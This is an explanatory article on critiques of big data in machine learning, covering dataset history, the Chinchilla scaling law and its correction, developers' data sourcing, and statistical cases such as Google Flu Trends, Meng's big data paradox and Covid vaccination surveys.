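# Critiques of Big Data in Machine Learning and the Case for "Good Data" Practices

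## What big data is and how machine learning uses it

Big data refers both to very large, linked collections of records and to the belief that their size yields better knowledge. In machine learning, programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning relies on these large collections, and most AI systems now in wide use are built with it. Since about 2011, scholars have argued that collecting data on this scale misleads researchers, harms the people in the records and gives power to whoever holds the data. Some of these scholars, along with other writers, have proposed better ways to collect, govern and use data.

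### Two definitions of big data

The definition of big data most familiar in industry began as business advice. In the late 1990s Doug Laney, an analyst at the advisory firm Meta Group, saw clients struggling with the records that online commerce was producing. *Deja VVVu* (Laney, 2012) reprints a February 2001 research note that divides the problem into volume (the amount of data), velocity (the speed at which data arrive and people need them) and variety (the number of incompatible formats and sources). Laney estimated that selling online could bring in up to ten times as much data about a single transaction, and companies that had come to see information as an asset were reluctant to throw any away. Because each data point loses value as the volume grows, Laney advised that a firm might collect only the data its current or imminent business would use, and analyse a valid sample where that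 was enough.

A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later turned the "three Vs" into an engineering definition. NIST (2019) adds a fourth, variability, for changes in the data's flow or structure, and limits the term "big data" to datasets that must be stored and processed across many machines in parallel.

*Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012) defines big data by technology, analysis and mythology rather than by size. People called all the Twitter messages on a given topic big data, but had never used the term for census data, which takes up more space. Technology is the computing power and algorithms used to gather, link and compare large datasets. Analysis is the search for patterns in those datasets to support economic, social, technical and legal claims. Mythology is "the widespread belief that large data sets offer a higher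 form of intelligence", with an aura of objectivity and accuracy.

An engineer can apply the NIST test without believing any of that. Even so, the NIST group noticed an "implicit assumption" in its own field that processing more data brings more value. It gave an example where this was true. Software got much better at recognising objects in pictures once researchers could process millions of images instead of thousands. "Mythology" is therefore a harsh word for the belief, which is sometimes right. The dispute is over when it holds, and in particular whether it holds for claims about people as well as for pictures of objects.

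Being able to link datasets matters as much as their size. Kitchin and Lauriault, in *Toward Critical Data Studies*, point out that governments have long kept very large databases, but took a census only every few years or drew a sample. A phone network or a supermarket chain records continuously, tries to cover everyone, and stores fields that other datasets also contain, so the data can be joined. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes how Netflix released roughly 100 million film ratings from nearly 500,000 subscribers for a competition that began in 2006, with numbers in place of names. Narayanan and Shmatikov identified several subscribers by matching some of those ratings with ones people had posted under their real names on the film site IMDb. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a second competition.

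### How a model learns from examples

A training dataset is the set of examples from which a machine learning model learns its patterns. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is a small one. Each example consists of a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which to a computer is a grid of 784 numbers, and a label, which is the answer someone has attached to the example. In MNIST, the label is a digit from 0 to 9.

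Training repeats one short cycle. The picture's numbers pass through a neural network, a stack of layers of simple calculations, which outputs a digit. A program compares that digit with the label. It then adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections between one layer and the next, so that the network's output for the same picture would be closer to the label. After many passes over MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, the network sorts digits well, although nobody has given it a rule for what a 7 looks like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes larger image models, in which early layers detect edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

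A network might have memorised its training examples, so researchers test it on examples they kept out of training. MNIST has 10,000 test pictures, and a model's score is the share it gets wrong. A fixed test like this, used to compare models, is called a benchmark. In the MNIST ranking of February 1999, which Barocas and colleagues reproduce, the simplest method misread 12% of the digits and the best misread 0.7%. Researchers now consider the test too easy.

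Such a score is a less certain guide to performance on other data. The agency that first gathered the digits took its training examples from Census Bureau employees and its test examples from high school students, so MNIST's makers had to mix the two groups before splitting them again. A team led by Benjamin Recht followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognising objects. Every model did worse on it, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Barocas and colleagues conclude that a benchmark is useful for choosing between models, but that the accuracy figure itself does not hold beyond the dataset that produced it.

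### From recruited speakers to the scraped web

Early datasets were often designed samples. For TIMIT, a speech collection from the late 1980s, researchers recorded 630 people reading ten sentences each, about five hours in all. Most of the readers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and 92% were White. They did not represent Americans well, and early speech recognition worked better for some groups than others. But TIMIT's makers documented the speakers' demographics, so anyone could see the imbalance in the sample.

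Consent was also easier to ask for when subjects came to a studio. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 datasets of faces from 1976 to 2019. One of the most influential, the US government's Face Recognition Technology database, was produced in fifteen photography sessions between 1993 and 1996. It cost $6.5 million and contained 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people, or around $460 a picture. Papers about datasets made in photography sessions often recorded that the subjects had agreed to take part.

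ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, took its pictures from the web and used people only for the labels. Its makers searched for each noun in WordNet, a database of English words, on search engines and the photo site Flickr. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check whether each picture showed what the noun named. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did this over several years. Paying people was worthwhile because labels collected automatically are often wrong. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), only about 10% to 50% of the labels taken automatically from Flickr were correct, depending on the category.

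Human labels are still judgments. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) note in *Data and its (dis)contents* that when researchers tried to rebuild ImageNet, changing how many workers had to agree on a label produced vastly different datasets. They also describe how researchers in the field came to see skilled annotation as slow and expensive, and welcomed large amounts of web data and cheap, non-expert labour instead.

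Web scraping is the automatic copying of text, images or other content from websites in bulk. It removed most of the remaining limits on dataset size. Raji and Fried found that the average face dataset held 2,032 images before 1996 and about 2.6 million after 2014. The newer collections had more varied faces, lighting and poses, and cost far less, but their makers could no longer ask for consent or record who was in them.

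Curators who build datasets that pair images with text hardly look at the images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how a curator starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of the web, and extracts each image's address and alt text, the short description that the site's author attached to it. Software downloads the images from those addresses. The curator filters the results, tests models on them, and publishes a list of the addresses and descriptions without the images. Extraction leaves out the rest of the page where an image appeared, including any notice about permitted uses. The owner may also have replaced or deleted the image before someone else uses the list to download it.

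Text needed even less human labeling, because a language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the text already contains the correct answer. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that this objective freed training data from human annotation, after which companies scraped whatever they could find, from Reddit rants to fine literature. Training datasets for language models typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. These figures cannot be compared directly with the image counts above because a data point is a token in one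 field and a whole picture in another, as Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains.

After this first stage, called pre-training, developers refine the model in post-training, often by having human raters judge its outputs and rewarding the ones the raters prefer. Outsiders seldom see the training data. Developers usually share the size of the dataset or its main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), but a company may release a model's weights publicly and still withhold the training dataset.

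### High-quality data and good data

When developers call a dataset "high-quality", they usually mean that it improves a model's measured performance. Readers can easily mistake the term for praise of how the data were obtained, but it does not depend on whether the people who wrote the text would approve. FineWeb, a collection of more than 18.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, is a typical example. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) calls it a high-quality corpus and says its makers cleaned the text and removed duplicates so that models trained on it would perform better.

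Data are good in the ethical sense when people have collected, governed and used them in ways they can defend to those affected. Ethical and technical quality sometimes go together. The same filtering that removes duplicates can also reduce privacy and copyright violations, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, and help developers document where data came from. But any such control is difficult with web-scale collections, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists this problem among the field's challenges.

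Careful data collection does not guarantee a reliable system. The face databases of the 1990s had willing subjects and careful records, but the commercial systems of that period failed when the light changed or somebody put on glasses. Data can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Raji and Fried describe LFW+, a dataset meant to correct a collection that consisted mainly of adults. Its makers searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager" and added what they found. The result represented young people better, but it exposed children's faces, rarely with a parent's consent. Fixing one ethical fault can create another, so it makes sense to ask exactly which fault a "good data" proposal addresses.

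Scientists commonly use a different standard, the 2016 FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. A dataset can meet all four conditions even if the people it describes never agreed to its collection.

### Chronology and main positions

The enthusiasm for big data is easiest to date from 2008, when Chris Anderson, editor-in-chief of *Wired*, announced that large datasets and applied mathematics would replace theories of human behaviour: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." ImageNet followed in 2009, as did an influential argument for large datasets by Alon Halevy and colleagues at Google. In December 2011 boyd and Crawford submitted a reply, an article of six arguments that quotes Anderson and disputes his claim. Other social scientists joined them, and the work became known as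 critical data studies.

Constructive proposals clustered between about 2016 and 2019, with FAIR among the earliest. The Good Data project began in Brisbane in 2017 and led to the 2019 book *Good Data*, edited by Angela Daly, S. Kate Devitt and Monique Mann. The survey by Paullada and colleagues includes three proposals from 2018 for documenting datasets in a standard way. By 2026, laws on the disclosure of training data were in force.

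The debate over big data has more than two sides. Defenders of scale argue that more data makes models more accurate and more widely useful, and that these gains outweigh the flaws in individual records. Statistical critics reply that a huge dataset that represents the population poorly can mislead more than a small, careful sample. Other critics argue that models trained on the records of an unequal society repeat its inequalities and strengthen the firms and governments that own the models. Reformers, including the Good Data editors, think people can use data for just ends if they change how they collect and govern it. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data from and about them. Supporters of refusal say that nobody should collect certain data or build certain systems, however good the documentation.

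## The case for collecting as much data as possible

Supporters of large-scale collection make claims of very different strength. *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) made the boldest, arguing that scientists no longer needed hypotheses because algorithms could find patterns in very large datasets without them. Anderson's model was Google, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them and had no theory of why one page was better than another. He thought science could work the same way, and wrote that "Correlation is enough." His main example was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and discovered thousands of unknown bacteria and other organisms. Venter knew that their DNA did not match any in the database, but he could say almost nothing about what they looked like or how they lived.

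Even that discovery depended on the theory that a sequence unlike any other must come from a new species. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, objected to Anderson's essay on similar grounds. He also objected to being quoted in it as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replied that he had never said this, disagreed with it, and had sent *Wired*'s fact-checkers something different. By his account, Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction."

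Norvig gives the example of a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses. Anyone who predicts that about half of future tosses will be heads is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin. In his view, large datasets change where the model comes from, because a computer can learn a complicated model from the data when a person would struggle to derive one. This is most useful for subjects such as human behaviour, where nobody has found an equation as simple as F = ma.

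### Simple methods and a trillion words

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, set out the careful version of the argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They compared two collections of English. The Brown Corpus has one million words, each with a grammatical label that experts corrected by hand. Google's 2006 corpus has a trillion words from unfiltered web pages, with no such labels and many spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The three researchers judged that the Google corpus was more useful despite these faults because it was a million times larger.

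Halevy and colleagues concluded that simple models with a lot of data outperform elaborate models with less. Their reasoning depended on how language software worked at the time. A program stored a table of short word sequences and how often each occurred, and used the counts to estimate which word was likely to come next. When the corpus was small, most sequences in new text were missing from the table, and researchers needed elaborate rules to fill the gaps. A large enough corpus usually contained the sequence, so the program could look up its count.

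They also thought that some tasks have a threshold for how much data is enough. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

Halevy and colleagues also advised using data that already exist in bulk. They argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced fastest because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes and leave behind examples of the finished work. By contrast, one project that encoded a chemistry textbook in formal logic cost $10,000 a page. This advice has aged better than their preference for simple models. Today's language models are complex, but they still learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons.

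### All the data instead of a sample

In *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger extended the argument from language to society. They recommended collecting all the data instead of a sample, tolerating some errors in exchange for more data, and often settling for correlations when causes are hard to find. They called collecting all the data "n = all", where n is the number of cases in a study.

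Their most detailed example is fire prevention in New York, where 200 inspectors faced 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings. A small team in the mayor's office built a database of all 900,000 buildings in the city, added records from 19 agencies on matters such as unpaid taxes, rodents and ambulance visits, and compared the data with five years of fire records. Buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had fewer severe fires, though the brickwork did not prevent them. Inspectors had been ordering people to leave on 13% of their visits, and this rose to 70% once the team used its predictions to decide which complaints were urgent.

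That is good evidence that the predictions sent inspectors to worse buildings, but it does not show that the city had fewer fires. Building inspection is also a favourable case for "n = all", because a city can list nearly all its buildings. Data from web pages and phone records leave out people who do not use those services, and collecting more data from the same sources does not correct that bias.

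The social argument for collecting more data is that small samples include too few people from small groups. A poll of several hundred voters can predict a state's result, but as Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger point out, it may include only two or three university-educated, single Asian American women under 30, too few to say how such women will vote. Similarly, if a disease affects one person in 100,000, a study of 10,000 people will probably contain no cases, while the records of 300 million people should contain about 3,000. If one word in a million online belongs to a particular dialect, a billion words of web text include only a thousand words of it, while ten trillion include ten million. Researchers who want to restrict collection therefore have to explain how else they would represent these groups.

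One way to include more people from small groups is to recruit them deliberately, which can be done with their consent but costs more and requires knowing in advance which groups matter. A larger collection contains more examples from a small group, but the group's share stays the same, and people who left no records are still missing. Processing can also remove rare items. Halevy and colleagues praised Google's trillion-word corpus for capturing very rare behaviour and warned against throwing rare events away. But according to Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, the version Google released counted five-word sequences only if they appeared at least 40 times.

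### The scaling law for language models

The arguments so far rely on examples. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, estimate how much more data helps. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each and fitted this law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

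Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mainly its weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

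Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data, keeping to about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier research had recommended spending extra computing power mostly on bigger models. They tested their conclusion by building a model called Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

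However, their published coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots on a chart and refitted the law. The original team had rounded an exponent too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
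| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected values, a model of Chinchilla's size and training data has a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens multiplies the last term by 2^(−0.3658), or 0.776, which reduces that term to 0.0584 and the loss to 1.957. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.1%, and training takes twice as much computation. With the 2022 coefficients, the predicted fall in loss would have been 0.029 instead of 0.017.

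Each doubling of the dataset cuts the data term by 22%, so the gains shrink as the dataset grows. Going from 10 billion to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.10, six times as much as going from 1.4 trillion to 2.8 trillion. A developer who wants to repeat an improvement therefore has to add far more data than the last time, which helps explain why collection has grown so fast.

The correction strengthened the practical advice. The 2022 coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods, while the corrected ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under three different ways of counting parameters. Predictions far beyond the measured range are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results and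 looked for versions of the law that fit each set at least as well as the version the standard method produces. When extended to much larger models, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

Within the measured range, the evidence that prediction improves with data and computing power is about as strong as any in machine learning. But D is only the number of tokens. The formula has no term for who wrote them or whether the writers consented to their use, so it cannot show that a way of obtaining data is justified, or that data used with permission could not produce the same results. It also does not show that more data corrects bias. As D grows, the third term shrinks toward zero and the model gets better at predicting text like the text developers collected, which means it also learns any slant in that text more accurately.

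### Running short of fresh text

The 20-to-one rule is now mostly of historical interest. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model takes less computing power to run after training, so developers often train small models for much longer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

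Training on that scale uses up the supply of text. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at around 400 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be training on all of it in about 2028 if trends continue. The Chinchilla law does not account for this limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that classical scaling laws do not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones.

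Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by training models of up to 2 billion parameters on it. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the training budget was 20 tokens per parameter or less, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Repetition can eventually make a model worse. Under the law Chai and Xiong fitted, training on 500 million distinct tokens gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, after which more computing power raises the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that models with 300 million parameters overfit after too many passes, meaning that they learned their training text at the expense of predicting new text.

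Researchers disagree about how these results carry over to larger training runs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) recommends fewer passes over the data as models and their token budgets per parameter grow, and finds that paraphrased and model-generated text also helps less at larger scale. By contrast, Chai and Xiong find that repetition becomes more useful as the budget per parameter grows. They measured the value of repeated tokens directly from training runs, and argue that inferring it from a fitted formula magnifies small errors. In either case, computing power can replace fresh data only up to a point, so developers have a reason to keep looking for new sources.

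Developers also filter web data to improve performance. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication and "quality filtering", and Anthropic lists deduplication and classification for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Such filtering departs from the idea that quantity makes up for poor quality. It may also weaken the social argument for scale, because a filter that favours standard, well-edited prose could remove the rare dialects that a huge collection was supposed to preserve. Neither company gives enough detail in these documents to check whether this happens.

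### How leading developers gather data in 2026

The web is still a major source, but the largest developers now draw on many others. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Some of this data came from Common Crawl and other public datasets, and some from Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, which it has used for this purpose since March 2024. The company also licensed material from rights holders, obtained private datasets from other suppliers, and used AI-generated text, "acquired physical texts", and conversations that users had submitted as feedback or otherwise allowed it to use. Anthropic writes that it deliberately included languages with less available text, such as Basque and Breton, so it did not rely on the size of the dataset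 alone to cover them.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a similar mixture for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google collects public web pages, code, images, audio and video, and adds private datasets on subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning. It also uses chats from its Gemini apps (with consent "where legally required"), text from its own models, and data from its business operations and workforce.

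Google and Anthropic both treat public web pages as available unless the owner objects. Owners usually object through robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit. Google writes that its common crawlers obey these files when crawling automatically, and publishers can use a separate setting, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of Gemini training. Anthropic writes that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate" and does not bypass paywalls or passwords.

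## The statistical case that more data can mislead

The people who post on the web are not a random sample of the population. boyd and Crawford made this one of their six objections to big data in 2012. Statisticians have since calculated that, in some realistic cases, millions of records from a non-random sample give an estimate no more accurate than one from a few hundred people chosen at random.

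### Six objections to big data

boyd and Crawford argue, to begin with, that big data changes what researchers count as knowledge. Against Anderson's claim that the numbers speak for themselves, they point out that the available tools limit which questions researchers ask. At the time, Twitter and Facebook had poor archives and search functions, so researchers mostly studied what had just happened, such as the reaction to an election or a television finale.

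They also dispute the claim that big data is objective. Cleaning a dataset involves interpretation, because someone has to decide which variables to count and which to ignore. Large datasets contain many coincidental correlations. David Leinweber demonstrated this by finding a strong one between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh.

Data can also lose their meaning out of context. Sociologists used to learn about relationships from interviews and observation. Phone records may show that someone spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but that doesn't mean the colleagues matter more. A list of "friends" on a social network may include relatives, celebrities and interesting strangers without distinguishing them.

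Another objection is that accessibility alone does not make data ethical to use. In 2006 a Harvard-based research group began gathering the Facebook profiles of 1,700 college students without their knowledge, and later released them as anonymous data. Other researchers soon worked out how to identify parts of the dataset. boyd and Crawford concede that it may be unreasonable to ask everyone who posts a tweet for consent, but they distinguish being in public, like someone sitting in a park, from actively seeking attention.

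Critics also worry about who gets to use the data. Social media companies can refuse access, sell it, or offer small datasets to universities. Outsiders then cannot check the results of researchers who have access, and those researchers may avoid questions that would annoy the company.

The most important objection for statistics is that bigger data are not always better. boyd and Crawford's main example is Twitter, which researchers liked because its data were easy to get. Twitter users are not typical of people in general, though news coverage often described this research as studies of millions of "people". Accounts are also not the same as users. Some people have several accounts, some share one, and some read tweets without one. Some accounts are bots. According to Twitter, 40% of its active users signed in only to read, so a study of tweets would miss them.

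Researchers also had little idea which tweets they were getting. Very few could use the full stream of public tweets. Most received about 10% or 1% of it, and it was unclear whether Twitter drew these at random, took the first few thousand each hour, or took them from one part of the network. If Twitter had removed tweets containing pornography or spam, a count of the topics people discussed would be wrong however many tweets it covered. Combining several such sources can make the errors worse.

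boyd and Crawford contrast this with a study of a single person. A researcher named Veinot followed a vault inspector at a hydroelectric company to see how a blue-collar worker finds and uses information, which earlier research had studied mainly among office workers. This is a good argument for matching the size of a study to its question. It is no evidence that a small sample gives a good estimate of an average, and the article offers no way to calculate when a large, skewed sample is worse than a small, careful one.

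### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-known failure of big data, was a success at first. Launched in 2008, it used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common search queries with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and built a model from the 45 queries that matched best. Early reports put the model's accuracy at 97%, and its estimates came out one or two weeks before the CDC's.

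The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it put the peak of the flu season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) explain in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that Google updated the model in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic. But by February 2013 the model's estimates were more than double the CDC's figures, and between August 2011 and September 2013 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

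Part of the problem was that Google had 50 million candidate queries but only 1,152 CDC data points to match them with, so some queries were bound to fit by chance. The developers had to remove queries about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season. More searches would not have helped, because Google needed data from more flu seasons. Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people to search for flu terms whether or not they were ill.

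Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics exaggerated the errors of Google Flu Trends. The CDC's own first figures for each week were incomplete, and it revised them later. The mean squared error of Flu Trends was 33 times that of the CDC's first figures in 2012–13, but about 2.5 times when that season is left out. They then built a correction that also used the previous three weeks of CDC data, which cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Even Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, prominent critics of Flu Trends, wrote in *Twitter* (2014) that the system's problems were not inherent in big data. Search data were useful alongside the official figures but were a poor replacement for them.

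### A formula for the error of an average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a practical question. Should a statistician put more trust in a survey that approaches 1% of the population and gets answers from 60% of them, or in a dataset that covers 80% of the population but that nobody designed as a sample? Meng answers it with a formula for the error of a sample average:

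sample average − population average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset. If the dataset includes everyone, f is 1 and the error is zero. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's answers vary. It is 0.5 if people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and zero if everyone would give the same answer, in which case asking one person is enough.

The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes that person. It is positive if people with higher-valued answers are more likely to be in the dataset, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two are unrelated.

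The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Let G be a person's answer, and let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. The only condition is that the answers in the dataset are true.

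Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough estimate, all the late polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Data from a large national survey suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump. If half of voters supported Trump, the error would be:

−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The combined polls would therefore show 47.5% support instead of 50%. A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this error, with 0.95% of Trump's supporters answering a poll compared with 1.05% of other voters.

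A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n on the same question, or 0.025 when n is 400. So 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as a random sample of 400, a number Meng calls the effective sample size. Statisticians already used that term for an older measure, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the older measure accounts for uneven weights, not this kind of bias.

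A researcher who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but the true figure would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A poll of 1,000 people with the same pattern of responses would be just as biased, off by 2.5 points on average, but its margin of error would be about three points, wide enough to include the true figure more often than not.

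The effective sample size is roughly f/(1−f) divided by ρ², so it depends on the fraction of the population in the dataset, not the number of records. With the same ρ, 100,000 records from a country of 10 million people, or 1% of the population, would also have an effective sample size of about 400. Random sampling works so well because it keeps ρ tiny. A random sample of the 231 million eligible voters of 2016 would typically have a ρ of about 0.00005, a hundred times smaller than Meng's estimate. Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because the dataset contains no information about the people outside it. Researchers need an outside benchmark to calculate it, such as the election result.

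Under the formula, a large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. In Meng's opening example, the dataset covering 80% of the population is more accurate unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If it covered only half the population, the limit would be 13 times. This supports Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger's "n = all", but only where someone can collect nearly everything.

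The same pattern appeared in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 adults matched to the US population on traits such as gender and race. After an adjustment for turnout, ρ for Trump was −0.0030, compared with Meng's −0.0045 for 2016. Without that adjustment, the 4,222 responses from Texas were as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 from Wyoming were as informative as one of 17. A published poll would probably do better, because those two figures come from unweighted responses and include people who did not vote. Chooi also used the 2016 value of ρ to correct the 2024 estimates, which reduced their typical error from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had stayed similar, which may not be true in the next election.

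### Vaccination surveys in the United States and India

Covid-19 vaccination provided a rare chance to test the accuracy of large surveys, because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose. The largest, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high.

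A survey by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per round. Its mid-May estimate was 4.2 points too high, but the CDC's figure was within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10.

The way Ipsos recruited people helps explain the difference. It drew a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none at home. Facebook invited its own users, then weighted their answers by age and gender but not by education or race. Adults without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and their share of the weighted sample was nearly 20 points below their share of the population. But weighting does not remove all the error, since the Census Bureau did weight by education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high.

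Small surveys are not always more accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in India. The Indian version of the Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A designed telephone survey of about 2,700 people overestimated it by 14 points. Three quarters of the Facebook sample lived in cities, compared with less than a third of the population. ρ was smaller in India than in the United States (0.0040 against 0.0079), but the error was larger because the survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population.

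The telephone survey did better than the Facebook survey but still poorly, with a median effective sample size of 9 compared with 2. A random design controls whom the interviewers call but not who agrees to answer, and weighting by age, gender, education and similar traits did not fix this problem.

### Whether one number can judge a survey

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that its vaccination figures were too high, but object to judging the whole survey by them. They built it to detect sudden changes in symptoms in particular cities and counties, which takes a large sample. A steady bias does little harm to that purpose, because an estimate that is always ten points too high will still show a five-point rise. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill in their community closely followed official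 case numbers.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. An early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, but a sample of 20 people cannot include someone from all 50 states. In a simulation, Reinhart and Tibshirani found that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Those samples are far smaller than the survey's 250,000 responses, but large enough to be useful.

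Two of their other objections concern ρ. It can rise even when nobody's willingness to answer changes. Before anyone is vaccinated, vaccination cannot be correlated with answering a survey. Once the vaccine is available, a correlation appears if the people who want it are also more likely to answer surveys. A rising ρ therefore does not prove that a survey is getting worse.

False answers are a different problem, because they also affect any ρ calculated from the total error. The Facebook survey asked people whether they had received a vaccination. Axios and Ipsos asked people whether they knew anyone who had, and offered themselves, a family member and someone else as answers. Unvaccinated people may have found the second question easier to answer honestly. Nobody had tried both wordings on the same people, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point error came from who answered and how much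 from what they said.

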